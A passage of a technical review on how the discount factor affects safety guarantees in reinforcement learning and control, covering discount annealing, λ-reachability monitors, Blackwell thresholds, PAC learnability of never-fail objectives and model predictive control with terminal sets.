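For any γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the exact result depends on the final γ, not on the schedule. If training ends at γ = 0.99, a doomed state in the corridor still passes the test when it is 69 or more steps from failure. Ending at 0.9999 raises that distance to 6,932 steps. For reach-avoid objectives, the computed set grows towards the true one as γ rises, so stopping below 1 instead excludes some states that should pass.

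In a finite system without randomness, a final training stage at exactly γ = 1 would remove the error. The discounted safety value lies between the true value and the present margin. The undiscounted update preserves the order of functions and converges to the true value when it starts from the margins, so it also does so from any function in between, including the discounted solution.

However, starting from the margins at γ = 1 gives the same answer without annealing. With a neural network, the last stage of annealing would also lack the contraction that corrects estimates that have fallen too low.

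### A linear system in which γ can reach 1

*Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz, 2021) studies a different objective, stability, which requires the controller to bring the system's state back to zero. Earlier work had shown that policy gradients, which improve a controller in small steps that lower its cost, find the best linear controller if they start from a stable one. Finding that first stable controller with policy gradients was an open problem, and discount annealing solved it.

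Consider a system with one number x as its state and the rule

x′ = 1.5x + u,

where u is the control action. Without control, x grows by 50% at every step. The cost of a step is x² + u². A controller of the form u = Kx turns the rule into x′ = mx, with the multiplier m = 1.5 + K, so the system is stable if m is between −1 and 1. Starting from x = 1, the discounted cost is

(1 + K²)(1 + γm² + γ²m⁴ + …) = (1 + K²)/(1 − γm²),

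provided that γm² is below 1. Otherwise the cost is infinite and gives the learning method nothing to improve.

Doing nothing has a finite total cost for any γ below 1/1.5², or 0.444, so training can start with γ = 0.2. The best controller at that γ is still unstable. It multiplies x by 1.149 at each step, so x grows about a millionfold in 100 steps, but the discount shrinks the costs faster than the growth raises them. The controller's total cost is finite for any γ below 0.757, so training can continue from it at a higher γ.

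| Controller | K | Multiplier m | Cost is finite for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 1.5 | γ below 0.444 |
| Best at γ = 0.2 | −0.351 | 1.149 | γ below 0.757 |
| Best at γ = 0.4 | −0.667 | 0.833 | every γ up to 1 |
| Best at γ = 1 | −1.087 | 0.413 | every γ up to 1 |

At γ = 0.4 the best controller is stable, so the next stage can use γ = 1. In this system, a single stage at any γ between 0.286 and 0.444 would also have produced a stable controller, but an agent without a model would not know that range.

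Solving a single discounted problem does not always produce a stable controller. Perdomo and colleagues give a system with two state variables, one of which doubles at every step. They show that for any quadratic costs and any γ low enough to start without control, there is a way for the control inputs to act on the state that makes the best discounted controller unstable, even though a stable one exists.

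Their algorithm finds the next γ by trial. It looks for a value at which the current controller costs between 2.5 and 8 times as much as it does at the current γ. For the controller trained at γ = 0.2, this means a γ between 0.53 and 0.69. If J* is the lowest possible undiscounted cost and γ₀ the starting discount factor, they prove that the algorithm needs at most

64 × J*⁴ × ln(1/γ₀)

rounds. In the example J* is 2.63, so the bound is about 4,900 rounds, although two or three are enough.

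The final controller is guaranteed to keep the size of the state to at most √(2J*) × e^(−t/(4J*)) times its initial size at every step t, with no time limit. In the example, the size of x therefore never exceeds 2.3 times its starting value, and x shrinks towards zero. If failure means that x leaves the range from −10 to 10, the system never fails from any start between −4.3 and 4.3.

### Why the proof works for linear systems

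With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, discounting has the same effect as damping. Multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ gives the same total as leaving costs undiscounted and shrinking the state by a factor of √γ at every step. Raising γ therefore gradually removes the damping.

The proof also requires progress at every stage. A nearly optimal controller for one damped system also stabilises a slightly less damped one, and the size of this step has a lower limit that depends on J*, so γ eventually reaches 1. This requires J* to be finite, meaning that a stable controller exists. A fixed controller's cost never falls as γ rises, so a binary search can find the next γ. Policy gradients reach the best controller at each stage.

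At γ = 1, a finite total cost forces the state towards zero, so the cost can be used to distinguish stable controllers from unstable ones. The safety equation lacks this property because it can have many solutions at γ = 1.

Even a limit on the control can invalidate the argument. If u has to stay between −1 and 1 in the example, the strongest correction at x = 3 still gives x′ = 3.5, and x grows from then on. No schedule for γ can prevent failure from a state above 2 or below −2.

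For smooth nonlinear systems, Perdomo and colleagues prove the weaker result that the controller is stable only near the point where the system should rest. Discounting is no longer equivalent to damping, so the method needs a simulator that damps the motion itself, which may be impossible with a physical machine. The cost can also fall as γ rises, so the method uses a random search instead of a binary search.

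In 20 trials on a simulated cart balancing a pole, γ always reached 1 within nine rounds. When training started from states at a distance of 0.7 from upright, measured by combining position and speed, the controller could recover from anywhere within 0.77. The best controller for a linear approximation of the system could recover from within 0.70. At a training distance of about 0.75, some runs diverged despite the damping, and annealing failed.

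Later proofs are also limited to linear systems but need less information or cover more cases. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) shows that annealing can find one controller that stabilises many sampled systems. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) extends this to a whole family of systems, with a bound of the same form but a factor of 1,024 instead of 64. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) makes large systems easier to handle by training only on the directions in which the state grows, and it also bounds the number of rounds before γ reaches 1.

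When the controller receives only some measurements of the state, *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) gives an explicit rule for how much to raise γ after each stage. *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (2025) also raises γ gradually for partly observed systems, but only as a heuristic for finding a first stable controller.

### Looking many steps ahead

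*λ-Reachability* replaces the single γ with two separate settings to ease the trade-off between accuracy and contraction. It learns the safety value of a fixed policy for use as a warning monitor, and does not search for a safer policy.

For each training target, the method draws a random number of steps n and takes the worst margin actually recorded over those steps. It may then add the current estimate for the state reached at the end:

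V(sₜ) = E[ min{ g(sₜ), …, g(sₜ₊ₙ₋₁), b } ].

Here b is V(sₜ₊ₙ) with probability δⁿ. Otherwise b is higher than any margin, so it has no effect. The setting λ controls the length of the lookahead, which averages 1/(1 − λ) steps.

Only b depends on the current estimates, so one exact update multiplies their error by at most the average of δⁿ, which is

(1 − λ)δ/(1 − λδ).

This is below 1 for any δ below 1. With δ fixed, the solution approaches the true safety value as λ approaches 1. Raising λ therefore improves accuracy and strengthens the contraction, but it requires longer recorded runs and makes the targets vary more from run to run.

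With λ fixed below 1, the solution is still too optimistic. On the long slope with margins of +1 and −1, solving the equation for a doomed state N steps from the pit gives V = 1 − 2w, where

w = [ (1 − δ)λᴺ⁺¹ − (1 − λ)δᴺ⁺¹ ] / (λ − δ).

When λ = δ, this becomes w = λᴺ(1 + N(1 − λ)). With both set to 0.99, as in the main experiments, a doomed state passes if it is at least 167 steps from failure, compared with 69 under ordinary discounting at 0.99. Raising only λ to 0.999 would raise that minimum to 798 steps.

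The tests used simulated humanoid robots that random events, such as pushes, could knock over. The baseline was the equation of Fisac and colleagues, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. The table compares the properties of each exact equation with the results on flat ground. Warning time is the time from the first alarm to the failure, as a share of the total time before the failure. Missed states are those that the monitor classified as safe although the robot later failed.

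| Method, with δ = 0.99 | Average lookahead | Error left after one exact update | Doomed states pass from | Warning time | Missed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed baseline | 1 step | 99% | 69 steps | 22% | 49% |
| λ = 0 | 1 step | 99% | 69 steps | 26% | 47% |
| λ = 0.5 | 2 steps | 98% | 70 steps | 57% | 32% |
| λ = 0.95 | 20 steps | 83% | 90 steps | 99.97% | 0.38% |
| λ = 0.99 | 100 steps | 50% | 167 steps | 99.98% | 0.21% |

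The one-step variant did almost as badly as the baseline, but comparing them can't show how much harm the discount did. Although the paper describes the variant as having γ = 1, its equation with δ = 0.99 is the same as the baseline's with γ = 0.99.

The variant with λ = 0.95 is stronger evidence that slow learning, not discounting alone, explains the gap. Its exact solution is only slightly less optimistic than the one-step solution, since doomed states pass when they are at least 90 steps from failure instead of 69. Yet the trained variant missed 0.38% of states, compared with 47% for the one-step version. Most of the improvement must therefore come from information about a failure reaching earlier states faster.

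δ still matters when λ is fixed. With λ at 0.99, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.9 raised the share of missed states on flat ground from 0.21% to 7.8%, and lowering it to 0.5 raised the share to 17.5%. Accuracy and contraction are completely separate only in the limit as λ approaches 1.

A monitor that sounded the alarm all the time would get a perfect score on both measures in the table, since neither counts false alarms. On flat ground, the mean squared error of the values fell from 1.04 to 0.09, which suggests that this did not happen there. With moving obstacles, the error fell only from 0.18 to 0.13. The labels also treat a run that ended safely as safe forever, so the tests don't count failures that would have come later.

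### Smaller gains on a real robot

The researchers then applied values learned in simulation to recordings of a real robot as it was pushed or had balls thrown at it. The last row of the table gives results for a monitor trained directly on the worst margin later in each recorded run.

| Method | Pushes: warning time | Pushes: missed states | Balls: warning time | Balls: missed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
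| Annealed baseline | 62% | 45% | 14% | 72% |
| λ = 0 | 74% | 32% | 41% | 54% |
| λ = 0.5 | 84% | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| λ = 0.99 | 81% | 20% | 74% | 31% |
| Trained on outcomes | 84% | 20% | 80% | 23% |

According to *λ-Reachability*, the short lookahead did well under pushes because noisy sensors make distant predictions from simulation less reliable. Even the monitor trained on outcomes missed about a fifth of the states, so a better learning equation alone would probably not close the gap to simulation.

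The comparison with the baseline is also less fair than in simulation, because the new method used two networks and extra training terms, including one for the sign of the value, while the baseline used one network and only the ordinary squared error. These differences may explain why the one-step variant beat the baseline here, even though both ended with the same discounted equation.

### Lengthening the horizon instead

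Another way to make a hard problem easier at first is to start with a short horizon and lengthen it, without discounting. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, do this by working backwards from the end. At the last step K, the safety value is simply the margin. At an earlier step k, without an adversary, it is

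V(s, k) = min{ g(s), max over actions a of V(s′, k + 1) }.

The value at step k depends only on values at step k + 1, so no estimate depends on itself. The equation therefore has one solution at γ = 1, even without a contraction.

Errors can still pass from later steps to earlier ones. To limit this, Feng and colleagues divide the horizon into windows and train separate networks for each. Before moving to an earlier window, they simulate the learned policies, correct the value network using the results, and freeze it.

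In the hardest driving task, two cars must pass each other in a narrow gap and reach their goals within 8 seconds. The new method, using 16 windows of ten steps each, succeeded in 99.7% of runs from typical starting positions, while the discounted reach-avoid method of Hsu and colleagues succeeded in 3.5%. The two methods differ in more than the discount, including how they train the policy, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of γ. The new method succeeded in only 9.3% of runs when it used a single network for the whole horizon, and in 66% without the correction from simulated runs.

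More steps also mean more opportunities for error. When Feng and colleagues halved the time step from 0.05 to 0.025 seconds, the same 8 seconds took 320 steps instead of 160, and success fell to 82%. They say one risk of small time steps is that errors pass from one window to another. Very large time steps also reduced success, because the method then approximated the cars' motion poorly.

With a reach-avoid objective, a finite horizon can rule out goals that take too long to reach, but a run that arrives in time has fully succeeded. With a never-fail objective, it can accept runs that fail later, because failures after the last step don't affect the value. In the paper's quadrotor task, the drone had to avoid a gate's frame and stay within speed limits for 1 second, or 100 steps. In the corridor, a 100-step horizon would give −1 to every doomed state up to 100 steps from the pit and +1 to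 doomed states farther away. A discounted test with γ = 0.9931 would reject the same states, but its values would be close to zero near the cut-off.

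## How close to one must the discount factor be, and can an agent find out?

In a finite problem, when γ is above some threshold less than 1, any policy with the lowest discounted risk of failure also has the lowest risk of ever failing. But the threshold depends on how rare and how late the failures are, and no amount of experience fixed in advance is enough for an agent to learn how rare and how late they are.

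### A policy that stays optimal as γ approaches 1

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ < 1 that is close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor, a threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Below this threshold, an algorithm can return a policy that is optimal at the chosen γ but not at higher ones.

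*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) explains why the threshold exists. In a finite problem, the discounted cost of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. For a constant failure rate p, for example, it is p/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or cross finitely many times. Because only finitely many policies pick one action per state, there is a last crossing, after which the ranking of these policies stays the same as γ rises to 1.

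For a never-fail objective, the agent minimises the discounted risk, E[γ^τ], where τ is the time of failure. This rises towards the probability of ever failing as γ approaches 1, so a Blackwell-optimal policy has the lowest possible probability of eventual failure. A γ above the threshold for Blackwell optimality therefore leads the agent to choose the right policy, though the discounted risk can still be far below that policy's actual probability of failure.

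### A careful action and a careless one

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The careful action fails at once with probability 0.01 and is then safe for ever. The careless action causes no failure for a while but always leads to one after N steps. For a never-fail objective the careful action is clearly better, with a 1% risk against a 100% risk. Their discounted risks are 0.01 and γᴺ, so an agent that minimises discounted risk picks the careful action only if

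γ > 0.01^(1/N).

The threshold is 0.9954 for N = 1,000 and 0.9999954 for N = 1,000,000. At γ = 0.99, the agent picks the careless action whenever N is 459 or more. A larger penalty for failure would not help, because it multiplies both risks by the same amount.

The threshold also depends on how risky the careful action is. The table gives the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), that the agent needs in order to choose correctly.

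| Delay before the careless action fails | Careful action fails 1% of the time | 50% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 22 | 145 | 9,950 |
| 1,000 steps | 218 | 1,443 | 99,500 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 217,000 | 1.44 million | 99.5 million |

An effective horizon of about a fifth of the delay is enough when the careful action is much safer, but the horizon has to be about a hundred times the delay when the careful action is only slightly safer.

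A learner that has watched the careless action for 999 steps has the same data whether failure follows at step 1,000, at step 1,000,000 or never. If failure never follows, the careless action is the better one. If outcomes do not depend on chance and the agent sees the complete state, the delay before failure cannot exceed the number of states, because a longer run must have repeated a state and, under a fixed policy, will keep repeating.

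Randomness removes this limit. Suppose the careless action instead leads to a constant failure rate of p per step. Comparing p/(1 − γ(1 − p)) with 0.01 shows that the agent picks the careful action only if

γ > 1 − 99p/(1 − p).

The threshold is 0.9901 for p = 0.0001 and 0.999901 for p = 0.000001. Lowering p can bring it arbitrarily close to 1, even though the problem has only a few states.

### Better rewards do not remove the problem

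No γ chosen in advance is high enough for every p, and *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that changing the reward function cannot fix this. In its four-state example, an agent has to reach a goal. It can try to arrive at once, which succeeds with probability just below 1, or take a slower route that is certain to arrive eventually. For any reward function, even one that depends on the whole history, and any γ below 1, some transition probabilities make the discounted optimum differ from the policy most likely to reach the goal. The proof needs only small changes to cover safety.

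Some methods preserve the original objective, but only for a γ that the user cannot calculate. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) combines rewards and discount factors so that the best discounted policy is also the one most likely to meet the requirement. Alur, Bansal and colleagues point out that this holds only if the discount factors are large enough, and that the threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities. For a related method with a similar parameter, they report that users set a large default value.

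### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies which temporal-logic requirements, such as "always safe" or "eventually at the goal", an agent can learn to meet in an unknown environment.

Their standard is PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. The user picks a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. The algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose chance of meeting the requirement is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

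They prove that a requirement is learnable in this sense if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a run has met it. "Stay safe for 100 steps" is therefore learnable, but "stay safe for ever" and "eventually reach the goal" are not.

The proof uses two environments in which the agent starts in state g and has two actions. One action leads to a good state with probability p, the other leads to a bad state with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The environments differ only in which action leads to the good state and which leads to the bad one.

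1. Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, its data are equally likely in both environments.
2. Any policy it picks from such data can be near-optimal in only one of them. So in at least one environment it picks wrongly at least half the time.
3. The probability of seeing no transition out of g in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ.

An algorithm that meets the standard in both environments therefore needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

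N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p), for δ below one half.

With δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,609 samples for p = 0.001 and 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed N is enough for every environment. The result extends to every requirement that cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps, because each can be embedded in a similar pair of environments.

Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on these environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell, which the proof predicts.

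Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements. In their version, the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state. One of the two states has a tiny probability of failure at each step, and the other is safe forever. If that probability is one in ten million, a million samples will show no failure about 90% of the time. Both proofs allow the agent to restart after a failure, so training in a simulator does not avoid the problem.

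These theorems rule out a guarantee after any number of samples fixed in advance, but not learning in the long run. In a finite problem, an agent that keeps trying every action in every state will eventually see every possible transition, but it can't tell when it has seen them all.

### Discounting makes the objective learnable

The difficulty is that the objective jumps at a leak rate of zero. An agent that stays forever in a place with a leak rate of zero has probability 1 of never failing, but if the rate is 10⁻¹², that probability is 0. However accurately the agent estimates the rate, it cannot rule out a value slightly above zero.

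The discounted objective has no such jump, because a small error in the estimated probabilities causes only a small error in the value. At γ = 0.99, for example, a leak rate of 10⁻¹² raises the discounted risk from 0 to 10⁻¹⁰. Alur, Bansal and colleagues call objectives with this property robust.

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, use this property to learn a discounted temporal logic. Under their version of "always safe", a run that first fails at step n scores 1 − γⁿ, and a run that never fails scores 1. The average score is therefore 1 minus the discounted risk. They prove that a PAC algorithm exists for every requirement in this logic. It plans only T steps ahead, where

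T ≥ ln ε/ln γ,

because nothing that happens later can change the score by more than ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, T is 459 steps, the same delay at which the careless action starts to look better than the careful one.

The learner succeeds because it no longer has to tell the two environments apart. When the leak is rare enough, both choices score almost 1. At γ = 0.99 and a leak rate of one in a million, the leaking place scores 0.9999, although an agent that stays there is certain to fail eventually.

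Discounting can also give a high score to a requirement that no run can meet. Alur, Bastani and colleagues consider the contradictory requirement "p always holds, and p eventually stops holding". If p stops holding at step k, the discounted score is the smaller of 1 − γᵏ and γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, an agent scores almost one half by keeping p true until step 69 and then letting it fail.

### Is a learnable objective worth the change?

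A defender of discounting can reply that an objective is of little use if no agent can learn it with a guarantee. There is also evidence that a short horizon can lead to better policies when data are scarce. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, write that a higher γ gives a better policy with unlimited data but rarely does so in practice. They split the loss, measured at the Blackwell discount factor, into two parts:

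- The bias is what the agent loses by planning for a lower γ, even with a perfect model of the environment.
- The variance is what it loses because it estimated the model from limited data.

Lowering γ can reduce the variance by more than it increases the bias. Lefebvre and Durand argue that this is especially likely when the agent can't observe the full state. But their bound on the bias contains the effective horizon at the Blackwell discount factor, so it can be very large when that factor is close to 1. Their test problems are randomly generated, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Such problems will seldom contain a rare and permanent failure, so they are weak evidence about never-fail objectives.

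For the careful and careless actions, the reply holds if the data contain no failure of the careless action. The agent then estimates that action's risk at zero and picks it at any γ, including 1, so a low γ does no extra harm. But if the data, or a model supplied by the designer, do contain the late failure, a low γ makes the agent disregard a known risk. A sensible approach would be to use discounting to learn about the near future and to check known long-term dangers separately.

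### What an agent has to be told

Prior knowledge can restore a guarantee for the undiscounted objective. Yang and colleagues cite two algorithms with such guarantees. The one by Brázdil and colleagues requires the user to supply the smallest transition probability in the environment, and the one by Fu and Topcu requires knowing how long the system takes to settle into a steady state.

A short calculation shows why the smallest probability is enough. Suppose every transition that can occur has a probability of at least p_min, and the agent tries every action k times in every state. It misses any given transition with probability at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. If there are m possible transitions, the probability of missing any of them is at most δ once

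k ≥ ln(m/δ)/p_min.

For m = 100, δ = 0.01 and p_min = 0.001, this takes about 9,200 trials of each action in each state. With p_min = 0.000001 it takes 9.2 million.

The agent then knows, with 99% confidence, which transitions are possible. In a finite problem, this is enough to find the safe set, which doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. If no policy is completely safe, the agent also needs accurate estimates of the probabilities to find the policy with the lowest risk.

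The value of p_min has to come from outside the data. A designer can supply it for a game with dice, but can hardly do so for a public road, where nobody may have recorded the rarest dangers. If the true minimum is lower than the declared one, the guarantee does not apply. The agent also has to try the dangerous actions during its trials, so outside a simulator it learns about some failures by causing them.

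Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still return a policy with a bound on its error. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, by Ashok and colleagues, which works within a time budget. The error bound ε may be 1, however, which gives no information about the policy.

### How high the threshold can be

Knowledge of the probabilities also limits the Blackwell threshold. Allamigeon and colleagues consider problems with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. Converted to an effective horizon, their bound says that the agent never needs more than

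1 + 4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋)

steps, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For ten states, W = 1 and M = 100, this is about 2 × 10²¹. An earlier bound that they quote, from Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, gives about 10⁴⁸ for the same problem.

The new bound is still enormous, but some problems need a horizon nearly that long. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one that requires more than (2W − 1) · Mⁿ⁻¹ steps, or 10¹⁸ in the ten-state case. In the start state, the agent can rest and earn nothing, or earn 1 point by taking a risk that has a 1% chance of moving it to the next state in a chain. From each later state before the last, it has a 1% chance of moving further and a 99% chance of returning to the start. Once it reaches the last state, it loses 1 point at every step forever.

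The agent therefore fails only after nine unlucky steps in a row, which takes about 10¹⁸ steps on average. If its effective horizon is shorter than that, the agent keeps taking the risk and is certain to fail eventually. In double-precision arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, so a program that stores γ in this format cannot represent a high enough value below 1.

Problems without randomness can be much easier. If an agent loses a point at every step once it has failed, it can find a policy that avoids failure by minimising its long-run average loss. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that an effective horizon of 8Wn³ steps is enough to do this in a deterministic problem. For ten states and W = 1, that is 8,000 steps.

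All these bounds depend on W, M and n. Allamigeon and colleagues note that no general bound exists without assumptions of this kind. The careless action is consistent with this, since its threshold approaches 1 as p approaches 0.

A bound tailored to one problem can be much lower, but calculating it takes more information. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (Boone, 2023) gives a γ above which every discounted-optimal policy also has the best long-run average reward, and proves with an example that this bound cannot be improved in general. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, evaluating the bound requires first finding the policies with the best average reward, but the user wanted γ in order to find those policies. Boone also gives a weaker bound that can be computed efficiently, but it applies only to ergodic problems, in which the agent can always get back to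 every state, and so excludes any problem with a permanent failure.

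## What happens after the horizon an agent was planned or trained for?

An agent can also ignore the far future by planning only a fixed number of steps, T. It counts every failure within T steps in full and disregards later ones, so it may accept a plan that ends just before an unavoidable failure. Engineers can prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a state they know is safe forever. Many simulated test runs have a similar limit, since they stop after 1,000 steps and cannot reveal failures that take longer.

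### Safe for T steps

Sₖ is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure for the next k steps. S₀ contains every allowed state. A state belongs to Sₖ₊₁ if it is allowed and some action leads from it into Sₖ.

Consider the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for k steps. As k grows, this set can lose states but never gain them, because a policy that avoids failure for k + 1 steps also avoids it for k. The set always contains every safe state, meaning every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A fixed horizon of T steps therefore never rejects a safe state. Its only error is to accept states from which failure is unavoidable but can be delayed beyond T steps.

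If a further step removes no states, the remaining set is exactly the safe set, because every state in it has an action that keeps the agent in the set. In a finite system without randomness, this must eventually happen. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* applies the method to a point mass that must stay between −1 and 1 but earns the most reward at 1.2. On a grid of 60,379 states, the calculation removes states where the mass is moving too fast to stop in time. In the continuous version, a mass at position x moving right at speed v is safe only if x + v²/2 is at most 1, since it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop.

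A method with a fixed horizon, such as the one Feng and colleagues use, needs no discount factor. They note that discounting can still help an agent learn to arrive earlier.

### A car that looks two seconds ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 35 m away and can brake at up to 5 m/s². In 2 seconds of full braking it covers

20 × 2 − ½ × 5 × 2² = 30 m,

so a planner that looks 2 seconds ahead finds a plan with no collision. But at the end of that plan the car is 5 m from the wall and still moving at 10 m/s. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 4 seconds and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. The car hits the wall after about 2.6 seconds, at 7 m/s.

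Replanning many times a second does not help, because each new plan also ends after 2 seconds. Suppose the planner keeps the car at 20 m/s as long as it can find a plan with no collision, and then brakes fully. The table shows the result for four lookaheads.

| Lookahead | Distance from the wall when braking starts | Speed on reaching the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 2 seconds | 30 m | 10 m/s |
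| 3 seconds | 37.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 4 seconds | 40 m | 0 |

Four seconds is enough here, but a car at 30 m/s needs 6 seconds, and a car at 20 m/s on ice that limits braking to 1 m/s² needs 20. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca et al., 2023) explains that a long enough horizon guarantees safety, but engineers generally cannot know how long it has to be. Even if they knew, planning that far ahead might take too long to compute.

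### Ending every plan in a safe state

In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to plan N steps ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the new state. The standard way to prevent failure after those N steps is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states that contains no failures and that the controller can stay in forever. For the car, the terminal set could be the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall.

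From 35 m away at 20 m/s, no plan meets this requirement, so the planner correctly reports a problem, though too late. If the car starts with a valid plan, however, it always has one:

1. Suppose the controller has a plan of N actions that passes only through allowed states and ends in the terminal set.
2. It carries out the first action and arrives in the state that the model predicted.
3. The other N − 1 actions still lead to the same end state, and one more action keeps the system in the terminal set. Together they form a new valid plan.
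4. A valid plan at one step therefore guarantees a valid plan at the next, and so at every later step.

The system only visits states on valid plans, so it never fails. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility. The proof doesn't use a discount factor, and the planning horizon N can be small because the terminal set guarantees that the system can keep avoiding failure after the plan ends.

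The proof assumes that the first plan is valid, the model is exact, nothing disturbs the system, and the controller can stay in the terminal set. It also assumes that the constraints do not change, so it would not cover a wall that moves towards the car. The controller can fall back on the rest of the old plan if it does not find a better one in time.

A small terminal set makes the controller overcautious. If it plans 2 seconds ahead and the car must be stationary by then, the car can never exceed 10 m/s, even with the wall a kilometre away. A larger terminal set, containing every state in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/10, removes this restriction. But for most robots nobody can compute the largest such set exactly.

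Lunardi and colleagues tested what happens when a neural network supplies an approximate set. A simulated arm with three joints had to move to a target just inside the limit of its first joint. Each controller planned 35 steps, or 0.175 seconds, ahead and started from the same 100 positions. The safety margin in the table is the percentage by which the researchers lowered the network's estimate of the highest safe speed.

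| Controller | Tasks completed | Violations with a 2% margin | Violations with a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal set | 69 | 31 | 31 |
| Penalty for ending outside the set | 69 | 31 | 31 |
| Strict terminal set, with emergency stop | 70 | 22 | 9 |
| Receding constraint, with emergency stop | 77 | 5 | 3 |

In the remaining runs, the arm stopped safely without finishing the task. The controller with a strict terminal set starts an emergency stop when it can no longer find a valid plan. It follows the last valid plan to its end while a second processor computes how to bring the arm to rest from there. This would prevent every violation if the arm could always stop from states in the learned set, so the violations probably come from errors in that set. The larger margin reduced the violations.

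The receding constraint requires only one planned state, not necessarily the last, to be in the set. That state comes one step closer at each replanning, so the controller keeps searching for a later one to replace it. This works even if the arm sometimes has to leave the set, as long as it can return within N steps. However, computing the emergency stop took up to 0.08 seconds, and this method would have only 0.005 seconds to do it on a real arm.

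A run that ends with the arm at rest gives evidence about all later time, because the arm can stay at rest. Few of the other experiments have this advantage.

Errors in the model can also invalidate the proof, because a terminal set provides no guarantee if it comes from the wrong model. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) compares three controllers for a simulated vehicle whose exact dynamics are uncertain. The controller whose terminal set was valid for all the possible dynamics never ran out of valid plans. The one whose set was valid only for the nominal model ran out six times, and the one with no terminal set ran out three times. A controller can run out of valid plans without crashing, and a terminal constraint gives it one more way to run out.

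### A limit on the probability of failure within T steps

When outcomes depend on chance, a designer may accept a small probability δ of failing between step 0 and step T. Mestres and colleagues turn this limit into a constraint on a sum of costs, which standard learning algorithms can handle. A step in a failure state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), an allowed step costs −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must not be above zero. Without discounting, this simplifies to

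E[number of steps in failure] ≤ δ.

The probability of at least one such step is never more than their expected number, so it is at most δ too.

With γ below 1, the constraint becomes

E[discounted number of steps in failure] ≤ δ/(T + 1) × (1 + γ + … + γᵀ).

Mestres and colleagues suggest replacing δ/(T + 1) in both costs with δγᵀ(1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ⁺¹) to restore the guarantee that discounting weakens. This change lowers the right side to δγᵀ.

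They trained a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation with γ = 0.99 and without this tightening. The table shows what their formulas give for these settings.

| | Humanoid | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a 10-second episode | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chosen limit, δ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Bound on the failure probability without tightening | 3 | 115 |
| Permitted discounted failure steps without tightening | 0.02 | 0.005 |
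| Permitted discounted failure steps with tightening | 0.0007 | 0.000002 |

The untightened bounds exceed 1, so they don't rule out any probability. The training program also estimated costs from segments of only 24 to 32 steps and counted no costs after a segment ended. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

The robots were nevertheless much safer than those trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The humanoid had to walk, squat and crawl while keeping its body within height limits, and while walking it also had to limit its tilt and stay balanced over its feet. Across five training runs per task, the share of episodes with any violation was substantially lower than with PPO, and the walking robot eventually earned similar rewards. In the squatting task, PPO with a safety penalty did about as well, but only when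 the penalty was well chosen.

The drone flew to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. Its violation rate stayed low throughout training, while PPO with safety penalties earned more reward but was less safe. Both robots then performed their tasks on real hardware without further training. Mestres and colleagues plot the simulated violation rates but do not report a failure rate for the hardware. Since a simulated episode lasted 10 seconds, the rates do not cover wear, drift or any other problem that develops over minutes.

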